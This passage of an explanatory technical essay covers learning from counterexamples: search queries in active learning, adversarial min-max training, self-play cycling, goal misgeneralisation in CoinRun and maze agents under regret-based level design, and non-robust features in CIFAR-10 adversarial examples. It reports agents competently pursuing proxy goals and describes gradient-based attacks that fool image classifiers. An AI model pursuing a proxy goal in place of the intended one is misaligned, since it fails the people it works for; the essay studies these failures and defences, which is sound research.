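A search can still save labels on the original distribution if one class is rare. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) compares two kinds of request. In a label query, the learner picks an unlabelled example and asks for its label. In a search query, it submits a set of rules, and the teacher returns an input that all of them get wrong, with the correct label, or reports that no such input exists. The paper's example is a hate speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but an editor can find some with a web search.

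Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes inside some unknown interval and no outside it. With label queries alone, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of *ε* grows in proportion to 1/*ε*, because the learner may keep missing a short interval. A single search for a counterexample to the rule "always no" supplies a yes example. The learner can then locate each end of the interval by repeated halving, so the number of labels grows only with log(1/*ε*). For an error rate of 0.1%, it needs about twenty labels instead of roughly a thousand.

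Beygelzimer and colleagues extend this to a yes region made of *k* separate intervals. Their algorithm starts with the simplest class of rules and moves to a more complex one when a search shows that every surviving rule is wrong. It needs at most *k* + log₂(1/*ε*) searches, and the number of labels again grows with powers of log(1/*ε*) instead of with 1/*ε*. Testing all the surviving rules together matters because a counterexample to a single proposed rule may fall just outside the end of one interval, correcting that rule but revealing almost nothing else.

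They also prove that a search query can always do at least as much as a label query. To learn the label of an input *x*, the learner submits every rule that answers yes on *x*. If the correct answer is yes, the set includes the true rule, so no input is a counterexample to every rule in it. If the correct answer is no, *x* is a counterexample to them all, and the learner can discard the whole set.

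These savings concern accuracy on the original distribution, so they don't resolve a perfect tie. In the ten-variable example, "*x*₁", "*x*₂" and "*x*₁ and *x*₂" all fit the collected data. A search for an input that all three rules get wrong finds nothing because one of them is the true rule, and the algorithm could stop with any of the three. To break the tie, the learner would have to search for an input that both "*x*₂" and "*x*₁ and *x*₂" get wrong. The only such inputs have *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

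### Worst-case loss instead of average loss

Adversarial training on altered inputs does not need a teacher who knows the true rule. It needs a designer who can say which changes leave the answer the same. Let *θ* stand for the model's adjustable numbers and *E* for the average over examples from the source. Ordinary training aims to

minimise over *θ*: *E*[ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ]

The objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* adds a maximum inside the average:

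minimise over *θ*: *E*[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *δ* is a change to the input, not the probability above, and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The model's score on each example is its highest loss under any allowed change, using the original label *y*.

The table shows both objectives applied to data in which *x*₁ always equals *x*₂ and half the answers are yes. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.

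| Rule | Average loss | Worst-case loss if *x*₂ may change | Worst-case loss if *x*₁ may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ (the true rule) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The data is the same in every column, but the true rule is best when *x*₂ is allowed to change, and the shortcut is best when *x*₁ is. The set *S* therefore supplies information that the dataset lacks, and the objective does not correct a mistaken choice of *S*.

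If the worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no allowed change to inputs from the source can fool the model. A low average loss does not guarantee this. By Danskin's theorem, an ordinary training step on the worst allowed version of each example reduces the worst-case loss, at least when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the paper's experiments suggest that such steps work anyway. For agents in simulated environments, researchers often use regret instead of the loss.

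### Opponents that improve

Angluin's true rule stays the same throughout learning, and so do the examples and allowed changes in the min-max objective. In self-play, each side's progress changes the problem that the other side faces. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this can help, using the Elo rating system from chess. If player *v* has rating *f*(*v*) and its opponent *w* has rating *f*(*w*), the probability that *v* wins is

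*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*[*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)]))

where *α* sets the scale. The effect of a small improvement on *P* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only about 0.01 once the learner wins 99% of its games. A fixed opponent therefore provides less and less to learn from, much as easy training pictures stop affecting a classifier that already gets them right. Playing against a current copy keeps *P* near one half.

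Training against the latest version of a player works if whatever beats that version also beats the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a program trained to beat rock will play paper, its successor will play scissors, and the next will play rock again. Each program beats the one before it, but none is better overall. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the same oscillation in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. In games with hidden information, self-play may cycle and produce strategies that are easy to exploit.

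The conjunction learner cannot cycle like this, because it never restores a variable it has removed. A self-play learner can forget how to beat rock while learning to beat scissors, so it needs old opponents as well as new ones. Balduzzi and colleagues keep a population of players and train each new one against a mixture of them. This greatly outperformed ordinary self-play in two games where players divide limited resources between contests.

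### What has to go right

Angluin's teacher always finds a mistake if there is one, and always gives the correct answer. A real generator may do neither. A search can remove a shortcut only if the generator can produce inputs on which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, the search is strong enough to find those inputs, they are labelled correctly, and the learner can fit them and generalise from them.

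Reach can fail even when the generator can alter the shortcut. Suppose *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are always equal in the data, the true rule is still *x*₁, and the generator may change either *x*₂ or *x*₃ but not both. A model that takes the majority of the three variables answers every allowed input correctly, so its worst-case loss is zero, but it is still wrong when *x*₁ = 1 and the other two are 0. Similarly, a limit that lets the generator weaken the pattern in the dog photographs but not remove it could leave the shortcut in place.

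An incorrect answer can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose the learner proposes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", and the teacher returns the example *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1, wrongly labelled yes. The learner crosses off *x*₁, the only variable that matters, and the procedure has no way to restore it.

More cautious methods can recover from occasional errors, but they need more proposals. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that proposes a complete ranking of *n* items and receives a pair that is supposedly in the wrong order. The learner reduces the weight of contradicted rankings instead of discarding them. If up to *k* of the replies are false, the number of proposals needed is proportional to *n* log *n* + *nk*, so each false reply can add a number of proposals proportional to *n*. But this bound assumes a limit on the total number of false replies. If a source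 of answers were wrong about every input of a certain kind, it would be teaching a different rule, and the learner could not detect this from the answers.

The label of an adversarially perturbed image becomes wrong when an allowed change alters what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. They then made changes within that limit that turned digits into other digits. The classifier's output matched human judges' labels on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. A smaller limit would avoid some of these errors but leave the classifier open to larger changes that do preserve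 the digit. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

Even when the generator can produce distinguishing inputs and the answers are correct, a weak search may miss those inputs. If the learner proposes all ten variables and the true list contains the first nine, the two rules disagree on one input out of 1,024. A generator that tries 100 inputs at random has about a 9% chance of finding it. With fifty variables and a true list of the first forty-nine, each try has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance. If the developers treat an unsuccessful search as confirmation that the proposed rule is correct, training stops with the wrong rule.

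A weak search can also be so predictable that the model learns the pattern of its examples instead of the task. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares an attack that takes one large step to raise the loss with one that takes many smaller steps. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained on the one-step attack fitted its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to the stronger attack. To check whether the stronger attack was missing inputs with a higher loss, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the search was adequate for attacks of its kind, though it cannot rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss.

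Finally, the learner has to make good use of what the search finds. A single counterexample corrects "*x*₁ and *x*₂" on all 256 inputs where it is wrong, because the learner can only express conjunctions. A learner that stores each correction in a lookup table would need all 256 counterexamples. A large network that memorises its counterexamples behaves more like the lookup table, and there are far too many possible photographs to correct one at a time. A small network may be unable to fit the counterexamples at all. In the same study of attacks, some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every image when trained against the strong attack.

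The learner's ability also matters when the learner is a language model. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked models to work out hidden regular expressions, which are compact patterns that describe sets of strings. A program checked each proposal exactly against the target and returned strings that only one of them matched. On the hardest group of simple expressions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random labelled strings and 23.8% with counterexamples. When it also had to reflect on its errors and repair proposals that contradicted earlier examples, success rose to 38.1%. The repair step helped because models often proposed expressions that did not fit the counterexamples they had already seen.

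Part of this gain came from grouping strings, since each counterexample represented a group with the same error. On easier expressions, giving the model individual strings instead reduced the full method's success rate from 85.7% to 47.6%. A stronger learner also had less to gain. On the second-hardest group of expressions, the full method raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 19.0% to 76.2%, but GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting already reached 75.0% with random strings and rose to 85.7%.

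## Simulated mazes with fixed or adversarially chosen levels

### The coin that never moved

A program that acts can learn the wrong goal, much as a classifier can learn the wrong feature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

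This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. Getting stuck behind an obstacle would instead be a failure of capability. "Go to the right" is a proxy goal, the counterpart of a shortcut, and in training it always coincided with "get the coin". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain the problem.

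Langosco and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure formally by comparing whether the agent's path is better predicted by a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward or by a mixture of policies without goals. In a small grid world, their test gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal when it walked to where the goal used to be, and a 7% probability for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition never specifies how low the reward must be to count as a failure.

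When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and randomising it in more levels helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, but Langosco and colleagues say only that it "greatly improved" the result.

The altered levels need not cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agents went for coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

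CoinRun levels also ended in a wall, so reaching the wall was another possible proxy goal besides "go right". When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The program also had a critic, a part that predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies for the same goal.

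It is hard to predict which of several co-occurring features an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In this larger study, shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. The choices were also fairly consistent, in that a single score for each object predicted which one the agents chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

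Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal did not include the same features. The mazes in the second stage contained only the new object, so a remaining tendency to seek the old one never reduced the agent's reward. Removing that tendency would presumably require levels that contain both objects.

If two goals earn the same reward on every training level, reward cannot be used to distinguish them, just as labels cannot be used to distinguish two rules that fit every example in a dataset. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for capable agents, showing that a method whose only guarantee is optimal behaviour in training may return an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. When levels that distinguish the goals exist but are rare, the goal the agent learns can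 depend on how training selects its levels.

### Building levels from regret

PAIRED was an early attempt to choose mazes adaptively. Its adversary looks for mazes that a second learner handles better than the first. Shorter routes earn more reward, so the second learner scores highest on easy mazes, and the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the first learner still fails. As the first learner improves, the mazes have to get harder.

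*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* proves that if this process reaches a Nash equilibrium between the first learner and the other two acting together, the first learner follows a minimax regret policy, meaning that its largest regret over all possible levels is as small as any policy can make it. The proof treats the adversary and the second learner as a single player whose gain is the first learner's loss, and applies the standard theorem for such two-player games. If success always earns a clearly higher reward than failure, and some policy can solve every solvable level, a minimax regret policy also solves them all. This result does not guarantee that training will converge.

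In the paper's tests on unfamiliar, human-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for their failures solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze. These 2020 results measure capability, not whether an agent has learned the right one of two goals.

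Training the adversary was difficult. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second learner. They turned to prioritised level replay, which generates levels at random and keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is high.

The original version of that method also trained on the fresh random levels, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this can weaken the result. Suppose a share *p* of training levels maximises regret, the rest are random, and returns lie between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is at most 2(1 − *p*) above the best achievable. If half the levels are random, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The gap disappears when the agent doesn't train on random levels. Their robust version therefore uses fresh levels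 only to estimate regret, and trains on levels it has kept.

### Average return against worst-case regret

Researchers had promoted these methods as ways to learn faster and to make agents more capable in new places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether they also help an agent learn the intended goal. Write *V*(*π*, *θ*) for the expected return of policy *π* in level *θ*, measured by the intended goal and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expected regret is then:

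*G*(*π*, *θ*) = [max over *π*′ of *V*(*π*′, *θ*)] − *V*(*π*, *θ*)

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. If the cheese is in the corner, for example, the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese. In a *C*-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than *C* below the best possible. The definition requires only one such policy because another policy that is optimal for the proxy goal might pick up the cheese on its way to the corner.

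Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* the larger share in use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two objectives:

maximum expected value: maximise over *π* the average of *V*(*π*, *θ*) over the training levels

minimax expected regret: minimise over *π* the largest *G*(*π*, *θ*) over all possible levels

Real training never finds an exact optimum, so they allow any policy within a tolerance *ε* of it.

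Their first theorem is about average return. If *α* is no greater than *ε*, some policy passes training within the tolerance, pursues the proxy goal optimally in use, and loses more than *βC* of the return it could have had there. In the proof, this policy follows a proxy-optimal course that loses more than *C* in each distinguishing level. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal course, which by definition loses nothing. Its average loss in training is at most *α* × 1, because it can lose no more than the whole return in any level. In use, it loses more than *C* in a share *β* of the levels.

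Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, 90% of levels in use are distinguishing, and *C* is 0.8. The proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in use.

Under the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the smallest possible loses at most *ε* in use, whatever the mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in the proof that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of zero has a regret of at most *ε* in each level, and therefore at most *ε* on average over the levels met in use. In the example, the loss is at most 0.02.

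The gap between 0.72 and 0.02 is striking, but the two tolerances set very different requirements. A policy can fail completely in one level out of fifty and still have an average loss of 0.02, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.02 requires near-optimal play in every level, which is much harder to reach. The first theorem also shows only that average return permits a bad policy. Whether training will find one depends on the learning method's biases.

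The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect. If it always finds a level whose regret is within *η* of the maximum, the maximum loss becomes *ε* + *η*. An adversary limited to non-distinguishing levels finds no regret in the proxy-seeking policy above, although the policy's true maximum regret exceeds 0.8. So *η* also exceeds 0.8, and the maximum loss under the guarantee exceeds 0.82.

Hidden information causes a different problem, because it can make some regret unavoidable. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two doors and allow one try. Any agent then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one version or the other. An agent whose worst-case regret is 0.5 could also have a regret of up to 0.5 in ordinary, fully visible levels without making its worst case worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add the unavoidable regret to their bound, which would rise from 0.02 to 0.52 in this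 example. They suggest that a refined objective could address this by continuing to reduce regret in the other levels once it can't be reduced in the worst ones.

Maximising the worst-case return instead would bring back the unsolvable mazes that PAIRED avoids, because if even one maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of zero. The researchers tried this in the corner maze. In most training conditions, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents failed to learn even the mazes where the two goals agreed.

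### Three environments and three ways to choose levels

The experiments used 13-by-13 grids in which each square had a 25% chance of containing a wall. The agent, again a mouse, saw the whole grid and could take up to 128 steps.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
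| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

These classes are approximate. Randomly placed cheese sometimes lands in the corner or behind walls, and a level with ten keys may have them all on the way to the chests.

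In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the proxy goal easier to learn by encoding the dish's position in six layers of the input and the cheese's in only one. When they gave each object one layer, every method performed fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. The extra layers hurt ordinary training much more than they hurt the adversarial methods.

The baseline was domain randomisation, which draws a new batch of levels from the same fixed mix for each update. Its supply of levels is unlimited, so training repeatedly on a small set cannot explain its failures.

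Robust prioritised level replay draws from the same mix but keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it samples new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them without training it. In others it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. Levels with high estimated regret stay in the store.

ACCEL, a method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random edits to levels just used for training and keeps an edited level if its regret is high. It relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. In that paper's maze tests, ACCEL agents solved nearly every maze, while level replay agents solved less than 80%. For their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed twelve edits at a time, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. None of these edits could turn a non-distinguishing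 level into a distinguishing one.

Both adversarial methods need to estimate regret, which requires an estimate of the best return possible on a level. The "max-latest" estimator subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved on that level. The "oracle-latest" estimator subtracts the current average from the true maximum instead. Finding that maximum takes only a shortest-path calculation in the two cheese environments, but in Keys and Chests it requires comparing 21,600 orders of collection. The oracle simulates a better estimator than most real tasks would allow.

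### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%, and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned to pursue the wrong goal competently until the share reached around 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they still did well on non-distinguishing levels but scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

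In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying mix, and some worked at lower shares. This was because the adversary usually selected these levels far more often than they occurred in the mix, so the agent got more practice on them.

ACCEL with the oracle coped at every share of distinguishing levels above zero in all three environments. A run in either cheese environment lasted 200 million training steps, with 256 mazes running in parallel for 128 steps at a time. If each batch brings in 256 new levels, domain randomisation sees about 1.6 million levels, and at a share of 0.001% only about 16 of them are distinguishing. It trains on each of those once. ACCEL samples about as many new levels, but it can keep the distinguishing ones, train on them again and fill its store with edited copies.

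Longer training only partly made up the difference. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance *ε*. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most adversarial methods did after 200 million. The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, because they also tried out levels without training on them, but this added far less time than the extra steps did.

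Agents with good average scores could still fail on some levels. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers took one maze and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Agents trained with stronger methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in certain ones.

### Where the search failed

The adversarial methods also had limits that correspond to conditions in the theory of counterexamples. Level replay can keep a distinguishing level only after sampling one, which never happens when the share of such levels is zero. In the main experiments, ACCEL did no better at a share of zero because its edits could not create a distinguishing level.

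In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With either regret estimator, it then filled its store with levels that distinguish the two goals, even when the training mix contained none. But the designers had to provide edits that could produce such levels, so the list of permitted edits plays the same role as the set of allowed changes in adversarial training on images.

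Another variant put the cheese back in the corner after each round of edits, except in a share *α* of cases. With *α* at 1%, an edited copy of a distinguishing level would stay distinguishing only about 1% of the time. This variant did worse than the one whose edits left the cheese in place.

Keys and Chests revealed a problem with estimating regret. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the mouse spends so long gathering keys that it has never opened more than one chest. Its best recorded return and its current average return are both about 1, so the max-latest estimate, which is the difference between them, is close to zero. The true regret is nearly 2, but the adversary is likely to discard the level because the low estimate suggests that the mouse has mastered it.

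With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. It also did worse than level replay, probably because copying levels made its mistaken choices more damaging. ACCEL succeeded with the oracle, so its search could find useful levels, but the estimator had led it to choose the wrong ones.

Several papers from 2026 take up this weakness. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of a closely related estimator. It needs at least one high-scoring attempt, which is least likely on the hardest levels. Their example is a maze where a locked door blocks the only route, so the agent must first find a key. Random sampling produces few such mazes, and their scarcity becomes a bigger problem as the grid grows.

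Mead and colleagues' alternative estimates regret from the critic's predictions along the agent's path. If the predicted return is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.9 near the goal, and the agent then wanders off, it could probably have earned a return of about 0.9. The regret is at least 0.6 if the predictions are accurate and the environment has no randomness. They also train a generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent sees it, which makes it easier to tell which parts caused trouble. The new estimator beat the older ones, and combined with the generator it outperformed replay methods by a margin that grew with the size of the environment.

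It is less clear that this would help with proxy goals. In CoinRun, the critic had learned to value the end of the level, not the coin. With such a critic, an agent can run past the coin without any rise in predicted return, so the estimator will miss the lost reward. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid impossible levels. That rule could exclude a solvable level in which the agent always goes to the wrong place.

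Another approach scores levels by learnability, defined as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because exact regret is infeasible to compute in complex environments. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a related argument that regret estimates become noisy and correlate poorly with success rates when rewards are sparse. But an agent that always pursues the proxy goal never succeeds in distinguishing levels, so their learnability is zero, the same as for levels it has mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

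### A correct reward on the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system should also make a more capable adversary. This is a reasonable argument about finding levels, but they still assume that the reward in those levels is correct.

A mistake in the reward would do more harm under adversarial training than under domain randomisation. If a programming error rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese was somewhere else, a mouse that went for the cheese would have high measured regret in exactly the distinguishing levels. The adversary would collect those levels and train the mouse to go to the corner, so the second theorem would still hold, but for the wrong goal. Domain randomisation with a 1% share of distinguishing levels would rarely encounter the error.

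The assumption is easy to meet in a maze, where a line of code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is harder to meet when the search finds unusual situations that the designers never considered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in such levels and encourage cautious behaviour there. For cases where no distinguishing level is available before the agent is used, they point to work on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking.

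## Image classifiers trained on adversarial perturbations

### One training step

Adversarial training on images starts from a labelled photograph and changes it only slightly, because no simple rule can label a new photograph the way one can score a new maze.

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for such experiments, contains colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) limited the total change to each photograph to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers.

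To train on a photograph *x* with label *y*, the program first computes the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the 3,072 colour values. This gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest. The program then moves the picture a distance of 0.1 in that direction:

*x*′ ← *P*[ *x*′ + 0.1 × *g*/‖*g*‖ ]

Here *x*′ starts out equal to *x*, ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient, and *P* brings the image back within the limit if a move exceeds it. The program makes seven moves, computing a new gradient each time. It then adjusts the network's weights with an ordinary training step that lowers the loss on *x*′ with the original label *y*. The seven moves approximate the inner maximum of the min-max objective. Since the network changes after every training step, the same image gets a different alteration the next time it comes up.

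The limit used here is called an ℓ2 limit. An ℓ∞ limit restricts the largest change to any single colour value, and an ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of the sizes of the changes. Many experiments on CIFAR-10 use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so each value may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

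Suppose the hidden pattern in the dog photographs raises or lowers each colour value by 2 brightness steps. If the search can change each value by up to 8 steps, it can erase the pattern from a dog photograph or add it to a cat photograph. This produces distinguishing examples even if nobody knows about the pattern.

If most of the dogs also stand on lawns, the network can go on relying on grass, because turning a lawn into a carpet would mean changing much of the picture by perhaps 100 steps, which the limit rules out. The search can cut the link between a feature and the label only when small changes to the pixels are enough, whether or not the feature is relevant to the task. It may therefore also cut the link for something faint but relevant, such as the texture of fur.

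### Features too faint to see

Ilyas and colleagues put this distinction into definitions. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a set *S* of allowed changes, the definitions are:

useful: *E*[ *y* × *f*(*x*) ] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

robustly useful: *E*[ min over *δ* in *S* of *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

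A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Let *f* be +1 when the pattern is present and −1 when it is absent. Then the product of *f* and the label *y* is 1 on every photograph from the source, but −1 after the attack. A feature for grass might agree with the label in 95% of pictures, so *y* × *f* would average 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the attack does not change that average. Grass is therefore a robust feature by this definition, although it is a shortcut for a dog classifier.

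Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are real regularities in the photographs or just accidents of particular networks. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture within the perturbation limit until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it classified 63.3% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

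The alterations could have added a trace of the new class's visible features, which would explain some of this result. In a second version, the researchers therefore moved each picture to the next class in the list, so that its visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it had learned from changes that people cannot see, even though it could also have predicted its training labels from the visible content.

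However, an input that fools a model is not always evidence of a shortcut in its data, because some attacks exploit nothing in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked whether pictures altered to fool one network also changed the outputs of four others, which were identical except for the random seed. If they did, the attack had probably used a feature that all the networks had learned from the photographs; otherwise, it had exploited a weakness specific to one network. When the researchers repeated the mislabelling experiment with random classes, the new network scored 11.3% with attacks designed to exploit such weaknesses, against 62.0% with ordinary attacks.

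Sharpness-aware minimisation, which leaves the dataset fixed, can remove many of these blind spots. It trains a network towards weights that still give a low loss after small changes to the weights themselves. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under a very weak attack of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average distance needed to disturb the features shared between networks was 0.38, the same as after ordinary training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

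### Storing a search in a fixed dataset

Ilyas and colleagues also showed that ordinary training on a suitably constructed fixed dataset can give a network some resistance to attack. For each training picture *x*, they took a second picture at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced similar activations to *x* in the last feature layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered picture the label of *x*. Any features that the network did not use still came from the randomly chosen picture, so on average they had no connection with the new label.

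This produced what they called a robust dataset. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and attacked them under two ℓ2 limits on perturbation size.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered test pictures | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
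| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robust dataset raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, with no search for adversarial examples during the new network's training. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered the network's accuracy by no more than 2 points, so a weak test does not explain the result. This counts in favour of fixed data because it means vulnerability depends partly on what the dataset contains. But building the dataset required a network that had already gone through adversarial training, so the dataset stored some of what that earlier search had found and did not remove the need for it.

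Storing robust features in a fixed dataset also lost much of the robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ limits, the network trained on the robust dataset classified 42.2% of images correctly under an attack of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6%. At 8/255, most of the successful attacks on the first network also affected its four copies, so it had again learned non-robust features, this time from the robust images. Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that a robust feature is made up of many fragile ones, and ordinary training can pick out the fragile parts. Searching for adversarial examples throughout training can expose this as it happens, because the search keeps attacking the features the network currently uses.

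### How much resistance, and at what price

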